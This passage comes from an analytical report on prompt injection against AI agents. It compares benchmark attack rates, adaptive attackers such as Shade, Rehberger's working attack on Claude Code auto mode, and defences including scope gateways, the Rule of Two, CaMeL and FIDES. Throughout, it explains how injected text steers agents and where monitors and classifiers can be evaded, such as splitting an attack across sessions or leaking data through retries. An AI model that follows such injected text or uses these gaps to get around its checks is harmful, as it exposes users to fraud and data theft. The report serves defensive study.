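A signature has limits even when nobody has stolen the key. In a further test, Safin and colleagues added a step that removed false claims of approval before the Validator saw them. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, about three of 72. The policy blocked these tasks too. A signature on such an approval would be genuine, because the Validator did approve the task, but it would not show whether the Validator had good reasons or had been misled by something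 it read.

Kale, writing in SC Media, proposes signing a record of what the user asked for. Software outside the model would combine the original request with a declared operation, and each tool would refuse any action that didn't match. This would stop the payment in the summary example if the declared operation was reading. If the user had asked for a payment, it would not catch a changed account number unless the record also covered the account. Someone also has to turn the user's request into a precise operation before the agent reads any malicious text.

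### Limits that travel with the task

Safin and colleagues' handwritten policy checks only the proposed action and the resources it affects. If the company normally lets its finance agent pay invoices, a policy like this would also allow the payment that followed the request for a summary. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps each task's limits in a signed record outside the models. A gateway checks every tool call against this record and narrows the limits whenever one agent hands work to another.

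The record describes a scope with four parts: *R*, the permitted resources; *A*, the permitted kinds of action; *D*, the permitted classes of data; and *X*, the forbidden combinations of actions. At each hand-over, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope allowed for the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The new agent gets only what both scopes allow, so the first three parts can never grow. Prohibitions can be added but not removed. In the invoice example, the task would allow {read} and the finance role {read, pay}, so the finance agent would get {read}. The gateway would block the payment even if the orchestrator never mentioned the limit.

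Budgets pass down in the same way. They limit things like the number of irreversible actions and the amount of computation, and a sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used. If a task allows two irreversible actions and the orchestrator has used one, the sub-agent has one left. If each sub-agent started with a fresh budget, an agent could get around its own by handing the work to a new agent.

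Muruaga uses these rules to prove that the possible damage cannot increase along a chain. Each resource *r* has a score, blast(*r*), for the harm that its misuse could cause. The resources that agent *i* can still reach are

*BR*ᵢ = {*r* ∈ *R*ᵢ : blast(*r*) ≤ *b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ},

where *b*ᵢ is the agent's damage budget and *u*ᵢ is the amount already used. At each hand-over, *R*ᵢ cannot grow, *b*ᵢ cannot rise and *u*ᵢ cannot fall, so *BR*ᵢ cannot contain anything that was outside *BR*ᵢ₋₁. The theorem allows a sub-agent to have as much reach as its parent, so the protection depends on how tightly the company sets each role. It also concerns a single chain. If an orchestrator starts several sub-agents at once, the gateway needs a shared total to limit what they can do together.

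The forbidden combinations apply across the whole session. For example, a company can forbid reading a confidential document and then sending a message to an outsider, even if it allows each action on its own. An orchestrator cannot avoid the rule by having one sub-agent read the document and another send the message.

Muruaga tested the hand-over rules in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the gateway made the expected decision in all of them. Muruaga wrote these scenarios, so they mainly confirm that the gateway follows its own rules. Muruaga tested the other checks on public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly instead of waiting for a model to make it. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it.

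The protection made the agents complete fewer user tasks. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions.

The rules also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list. Of the attacks that aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The fraudster's invoice would be an attack of this kind if Alice had asked for a payment, since the gateway doesn't check whether an account number is right. Checking the number requires per-call authorisation of the values.

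The gateway also starts a new history with each session. When Muruaga split an attack so that an agent read the data in one session and sent it in another, the gateway allowed both steps.

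## How often models are steered and what it costs

A forged invoice costs Alice's company money only if four things happen. The invoice's text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, the system has to permit the resulting action, and the action has to cause a loss. Let *e*, *s*, *p* and *l* be the probabilities of exposure, steering, permission and loss, each assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that one forged invoice costs the company money is then

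*e* × *s* × *p* × *l*.

Company announcements and news reports often give a single "attack success rate" without specifying whether it measures how often the model was steered or how often the resulting action was permitted. These rates can be as far apart as 100% and zero, as they were when Lan and colleagues tested a list of allowed domains and in ScopeGate's trials with forbidden payouts.

### What the benchmarks count

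Later tests have followed the design of two 2024 benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Both put hostile text into the output of simulated tools and check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. Because the agent is almost certain to encounter the text, the score mostly measures how often the text steers it. The original results are for models that companies have since replaced, but researchers still use the tasks. Muruaga, for example, used them to test a gateway.

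Mellafe Zuvic reports a more recent test of 27 models that also measures steering. An attack succeeds if the model issues an unauthorised tool call or reproduces a planted test string. The test software stops any data from being sent out. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. The difference matters because companies can save money by using cheaper models for routine work such as sorting mail, which involves reading a lot of text from strangers.

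Individual models varied widely around the two averages. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that both groups had models with unusually high rates. The averages have no confidence intervals, and the grouping is based on an inference about which models suit high-volume work, not on data about which models companies use.

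The wording of the attack also made a large difference. Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with text that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with the crude version and 45.9% with the other, and Gemma 3 12B went from zero to 57.1%. A low score may therefore mean only that the attack was poorly worded. The effect wasn't universal, since Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, became less likely to comply when the test was in Spanish, perhaps because it had trouble with the tool-call format.

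Some tests measure steering and permission together. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives programming agents reports of software problems that contain hostile text. Its 696 hostile variants all derive from six original reports. Hyrax (2026) describes what appears to be the same benchmark and reports that 66.5% of the malicious reports got past every safeguard in the model and the program around it. The program seemed to add very little protection. In Cursor, a programming tool, the rate was 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Attacks that tried to get the agent to install hostile software succeeded 96.6% of the time, since installing software is a normal part of a programmer's work. These models are no longer the newest, so the rates are probably too high for current ones.

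A model can also resist an attack by failing to do anything useful. *CodeIPI*, another test for programming agents, therefore scores resistance, completed tasks and explicit warnings about the attack separately. Its agents have no network connection, so the test cannot measure whether stolen data would have got out.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closer to measuring loss. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for simulated consequences such as data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor also advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates, including what it calls the only known success against Gemini 4 Carbon. This makes the benchmark useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often an ordinary hostile email would work.

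### Current models and repeated tries

In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026).

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries:

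| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 tries. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but the other companies' public services may have had them. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks designed for a particular model make it look worse than the rest.

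For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 tries was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and zero when it called tools. Tool calling is the closest of the three to version B of Alice's assistant. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's upgrade to the model, so these figures describe the previous version.

OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI's and Gray Swan's percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge whose model is safer.

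Repeated tries help an attacker, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every try were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections succeeded against an older model 4.7% of the time after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the tries were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so trying again on a hard one adds little.

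Defenses for computer use have improved. According to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, attackers given 200 tries at each of 14 computer-use scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two. VentureBeat also reports that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but later coding results show that a perfect record can mean little.

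### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that defences tested on fixed attacks look stronger than they are, because attackers who can study a defence will adapt to it. Anthropic cites the paper and supplements its own fixed tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each. The company later built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks.

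The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning. The last column shows that share after adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
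| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's rate rose about 34-fold although the model and the scenarios stayed the same. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's service passes it any request that a filter judges may involve hacking. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. In any case, customers get the whole service, including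 the fallback to the older model.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Shade trains on the scenarios it attacks. A real attacker rarely knows a company's exact agent setup, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Zero successes in 720 tries

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Auto mode replaces most requests for human approval with automatic checks. Probes scan what the tools return, and a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or contrary to what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against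 Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether the three models shared those 720 attempts, but the other percentages suggest that each model was tested on all of them. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex with its own automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time, which is 42 out of 720. The average for the three Claude models with no extra safeguards was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts and cannot come from a total of 720.

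A perfect score still leaves room for a small failure rate. The 95% limit that applied to ScopeGate's ten harmless calls has a simple approximation when the number of independent attempts, *n*, is large:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If all 720 attempts are independent, the limit is about 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario may nearly always end the same way, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4.2%. Combining the three models would lower the limit to 0.14% if all 2,160 attempts were independent, but there would still be only 72 scenarios. The rates for repeated tries against Opus 4.5 suggest that runs of the same scenario are partly independent, which would put the limit between these extremes.

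These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, which makes the test fairer, but the attacker could not adapt to auto mode.

The zero successes with auto mode are weak evidence that auto mode itself helps, because only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without it. The Codex figures are better evidence of what automatic review can add, since the rate of successful attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out protections built into the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

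Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier initially missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept secret. This test measures only whether the classifier permits harmful actions, because those actions are already in the records.

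### Approval by people and by software

Anthropic also tested how well people do the same job. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and approve the agent's commands. At one point, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check, refusing only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

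The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Real users don't seem much stricter. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, although most of those requests are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which suggests that people consider a few important decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones. Alice might therefore do better than the testers if version B asked her only about payments to new accounts.

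Neither figure measures how often an attack would lead to a loss, because the researchers supplied the dangerous command themselves. Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These harms did not necessarily involve an attacker, and a model graded them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

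In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a reply to Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

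Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. These samples are tiny, and three out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but they show that the zero from August did not cover every kind of attack. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful program.

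Willison has long argued that security needs a different standard from other software. In a 2025 post collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison writes that "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that works. The argument is most persuasive when attacks are easy to repeat. An attacker forging a convincing invoice for one company may get only one chance, but a hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost. If an assistant read the email in every inbox and nothing blocked the resulting action, a steering rate of 0.1% would still produce one success on average.

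### The same steering in versions A and B

Much depends on what happens after the model follows the text, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose attackers send 1,000 forged invoices to companies that use Alice's assistant, and the model reads them all. In both version A and version B, it gives the fraudster's account number in 2% of cases. Each payment is £4,200, and nobody recovers the money.

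In version A, the system always lets the answer appear, and Alice then makes the wrong payment herself in one case out of ten. Version B pays automatically in the second column. In the third, Alice must approve each payment and refuses 13.6% of the wrong ones, a rate taken from Anthropic's testers. In the last, ordinary software compares the account with the company's supplier records and misses 1% of the wrong payments because the records contain errors.

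| | Version A | Version B, no check | Version B, Alice approves | Version B, account check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong account numbers produced | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong payments made | 2 | 20 | 17.3 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | £8,400 | £84,000 | £72,600 | £840 |

The model is equally easy to steer in both versions, but version B without a check loses ten times as much as version A. With a good check on the account number, it loses a tenth as much. Under these assumptions, version B is at least as safe as version A if its check lets through no more than 10% of the wrong payments, the same share that Alice misses on her own.

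A better model reduces every figure in the bottom row by the same proportion. If steering fell from 2% to 0.1%, version A would lose £420 and version B without a check would lose £4,200, half of what version A lost with the weaker model. A company with an old model in a read-only assistant may therefore face a greater loss than one with a strong model that can pay bills, though the second company depends on the steering rate staying low when attackers adapt.

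The comparison changes if the attacker wants data instead of money. If version A's chat window loads outside images, data can leave without Alice deciding anything, and version A then loses as much as version B. The table also assumes equal exposure, which understates version B's risk. Alice uses version A when she has a question, but the company might leave version B to process hundreds of invoices overnight.

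### Attacks outside laboratories

Nobody has published the real values for this calculation. Companies can count the losses they notice, but they rarely know how many hostile documents their models read or how many of those they ignored. Benchmarks record every attempt, but they don't measure losses because no real money is involved.

Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. Multiplying this figure by a benchmark's success rate would greatly overstate the expected loss, because most attempts that steer a model in a test would not lead to a breach of that size.

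Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's findings on planted product recommendations are further evidence of attackers' interest. Known losses have been modest so far. Most of the money in the Grok transfer came back, and Cline found no theft of user data.

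In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened. Willison also predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and wrote in August that he would welcome being proved wrong by the end of the year.

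## Designs that limit or track authority

Training and filters have made models much harder to steer, but attackers who adapt or keep trying still sometimes succeed. Some designers therefore assume that a model will occasionally follow an attacker's text, and they try to limit the harm it can do when that happens. They can take authority away from a model that reads untrusted text, or they can let the system keep its authority but record where each value came from, so that ordinary software can block actions influenced by untrusted sources.

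### Privileges that fall as the model reads

David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This applies the principle of least privilege from moment to moment as the model reads.

After version A of Alice's assistant read a supplier's invoice, it could look up only what the company would show that supplier, so a line in the invoice could not make it search the salary folder. If Alice wanted the invoice compared with the purchase order, the software would have to fetch the order before the assistant read the invoice. Version B would lose its mail and payment tools as soon as it read the invoice.

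The rule works only if the software can identify who wrote the text. A colleague saved the forged invoice to the shared folder. If the software treated that colleague as the author, it would reduce the assistant's privileges only to the colleague's, which might include approving payments. The rule also doesn't stop version A from repeating the fraudster's account number to Alice, because answering her question requires no further privilege.

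Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that a strict form of the rule prevents certain leaks. The proof, which a computer has checked, covers agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted and send every tool call through a monitor outside the model. It compares such an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys a stranger's text. Let *L*(*X*) be the set of pairs of private data that an attacker can tell apart by sending text to agent *X* and watching what comes out. The real agent is relatively secure if

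*L*(agent) ⊆ *L*(reference).

When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Dongol shows that, for every plan, an injection then reveals nothing that the attacker could not have learned from the task itself. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not when each was sent.

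The data an injected call can leak depends on when the agent gives up its mail tool. If the agent reads the invoice, then the salary folder, and only then gives up the tool, an injected call can send out the salaries before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the invoice but before opening the salary folder, a call made before then can still send out anything stored in the agent's memory from earlier sessions.

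The theorem would not protect Alice's payment, because Dongol covers only leaks and sets aside attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything. The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, which is how version B works. A monitor that blocked every call would satisfy the definition, so someone has to measure separately whether the agent still gets its work done.

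### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler test, which anyone can apply, is to check whether a list of tools combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who connect their own tools to avoid it entirely, because no vendor can check every mix of tools. A single connector, such as the one for GitHub, can supply all three.

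Version A has access to private data and untrusted invoices, but it can't send data out as long as its window shows only plain text. Version B can send data out through its mail tool, which completes the trifecta. Removing the ability to send data out, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode largely does, would make data theft much harder.

But some harmful actions don't leak any data. Suppose the company takes away version B's mail and payment tools and lets it only update supplier records. Version B now passes the test, but a forged invoice could make it replace the printer's account number with a fraudster's, and the accounts department would pay the fraudster the following month. An email could also get the assistant to delete Alice's messages, which requires no way to send data out.

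Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by counting changes as well as leaks. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own, and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

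Version A passes because it has only the first two properties, reading untrusted input and having access to sensitive data. Version B fails because it can also make changes, even if it can only edit supplier records. Meta describes three ways to fix an email assistant that has all three properties. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Alice's company can't use the first two fixes, because its invoices come from outside and its payment system is sensitive, so the remaining option is to check each payment.

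An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta says such a switch must be one-way. Any hostile text from the web stays in the prompt, so restoring the ability to communicate would restore the danger. Tools stay removed in Dongol's theorem for the same reason.

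The Rule of Two also has gaps. The executive director who received a false sales report was using an assistant that could satisfy the rule. The harm from misinformation depends on what the reader does with it, though Meta lists it as a less serious result of injection. Human approval satisfies the rule even if the person approves nearly everything, a failure that Meta acknowledges. An assistant without sensitive access can also do harm. One of Meta's two examples, a research assistant that fills in web forms, could post spam on other people's sites if an attacker steered it. Meta writes that an injection would have "no meaningful impact" on the other, an email assistant, and that may be true in a test environment.

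All three rules restore least privilege, but least privilege cannot remove authority that a program needs to do its job. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to its statistics file, and version B needs to make payments. A design that lets version B make payments has to distinguish honest ones from fraudulent ones.

### A planner that never reads the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

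If Alice requests a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2 to Alice. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can delete or forward anything.

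The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model if the controller can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories. For any other answer, the privileged model sees only a name that stands for it.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" in the article that introduced it. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the quarantined model's output to persuade Alice to copy private data into a website.

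Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind examined the pattern and found a more basic weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. Text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model sees only a variable name in place of the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

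*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says that the two-model pattern protects control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not data flow (the values those actions use). In version B, a forged invoice could no longer add a step that forwards Alice's mail, but it could still supply the account number for the payment she asked for.

### One request through CaMeL

The Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to protect the values too. Suppose Alice asks it to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison uses this request to show how the system works:

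1. **Planning.** The privileged model reads Alice's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. **Reading.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records the source.
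3. **Extracting.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value that must have the format of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email.
4. **Checking.** Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies the policy for sending mail, under which the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's address is one that Alice's settings already trust, the message goes. If not, the system can ask her to approve it.

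The privileged model wrote the program, including the reminder's subject and wording, from Alice's request alone. An instruction in the email to forward her other messages would have no effect, because the program has no step that forwards them. If the email led the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, the policy would catch it at step 4.

A system with the same design could pay the printer. It would tag the account number as coming from an invoice, and a policy could reject any such number that did not match the company's supplier records. This is per-call authorisation with extra information about each value.

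CaMeL mainly restores provenance tracking, although its name refers to capabilities. Its "capabilities" are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. A capability in Hardy's sense would itself give the program the right to use a resource, whereas CaMeL's interpreter only uses the tags to decide whether to allow a call. The tags are closer to the labels in Rajani and colleagues' model.

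This design could also improve privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on Alice's own computer. The company that provides the larger planning model would then never receive her mail.

### CaMeL's gaps

CaMeL's designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In a passage that Willison quotes, they point out that people must write and maintain security policies, and that users who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

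A permitted action can also carry false content. If Alice asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, an entry in her calendar can change the text of the message, though not its recipient. The policies are even harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A policy can restrict a payment tool, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

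*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one gap in CaMeL's tracking, which arises when a program skips a step. In a simplified example, a program sets a public value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the value, so CaMeL never marks it as secret. The unchanged "yes" still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step could send an email because of it. Rajani and colleagues' explicit-only tracking also misses this kind of indirect influence.

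Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL retries a program after a failure, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data. Each retry might reveal one yes-or-no fact, and enough retries could reveal the whole secret. These leaks are gaps in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks, because the attacker would still need the privileged model to write a suitable program, and that model doesn't read the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, closes the gaps with a machine-checked proof that covers agents that write and run code. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, an agent built on LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

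### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers who reran CaMeL on AgentDojo all found that it stopped almost every attack but failed to complete most ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each present a competing defence and compare it with CaMeL. *CapLite* (2026) averages results over 15 small models. *SecureClaw* and *Kairos* also tested Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a policy but does not separate the planner from what the agent reads.

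| Test | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% | 82.1% |
| *CapLite* | 0.14% | 24.9% | not given here |

In *Kairos*, the two stronger undefended agents completed 82.7% and 87.0% of ordinary tasks, so CaMeL roughly halved the share completed. Progent's score differs by more than 20 points between the two tests, which shows how much scores depend on the model and on how researchers connect a defence to the benchmark.

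A 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers reports a smaller loss for CaMeL and a similar system, of up to 30% of tasks. *Kairos* ran CaMeL with its policy checks on, which may explain part of the difference. Garby and colleagues report that turning on those checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Without them, CaMeL still keeps strangers from adding steps to the plan, but it no longer checks the values, and that check was its main advance over the two-model pattern.

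*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and weaker defences on newly written attack cases. CaMeL let 2.5% of the attacks succeed, down from 17.5% with no defence, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence let 7.5% succeed and completed 90%. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit a test of only 40 cases, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% could be the difference between one success and three. A company that sorts newsletters might reasonably choose the more useful defence, but an attacker can repeat any attack that works, which matters more for a company that pays invoices.

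### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks sources, but lets the planner see more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read *x*, then

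*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Two policies use these labels. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted text has not influenced the decision. The second lets it send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy alone would keep the salary folder from outsiders even if an injection succeeded, though it would not stop the injection itself.

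CaMeL's planner writes a whole program in advance, while the planner in FIDES chooses one call at a time and sees the trusted parts of each result. FIDES replaces the untrusted parts with variable names. The planner can read the text a variable holds if it has to, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks the consequential tools. In effect, FIDES delays the falling-privileges rule until the planner needs to read untrusted text.

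The planner can often complete a task without reading untrusted text. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if an email requests one. The planner needs to know only whether the email requests a meeting, and a quarantined model can answer yes or no. Because that answer cannot carry an instruction, a company might allow a consequential action to depend on it. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the date and time, and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A stranger could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but could not use the email to trigger a payment.

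Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies turned off. With the policies on, none succeeded against either. The difference was in how many ordinary tasks each could still complete:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
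|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES therefore completed some of the tasks that the policies had blocked, except in travel, where the policies blocked few and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

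The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a real company could not do because it doesn't know where the next attack will appear. In one banking task, the agent was told to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious by its amount, which was labeled trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. This was allowed, but in a real bank a stranger who sends money to the account holder also chooses the amount.

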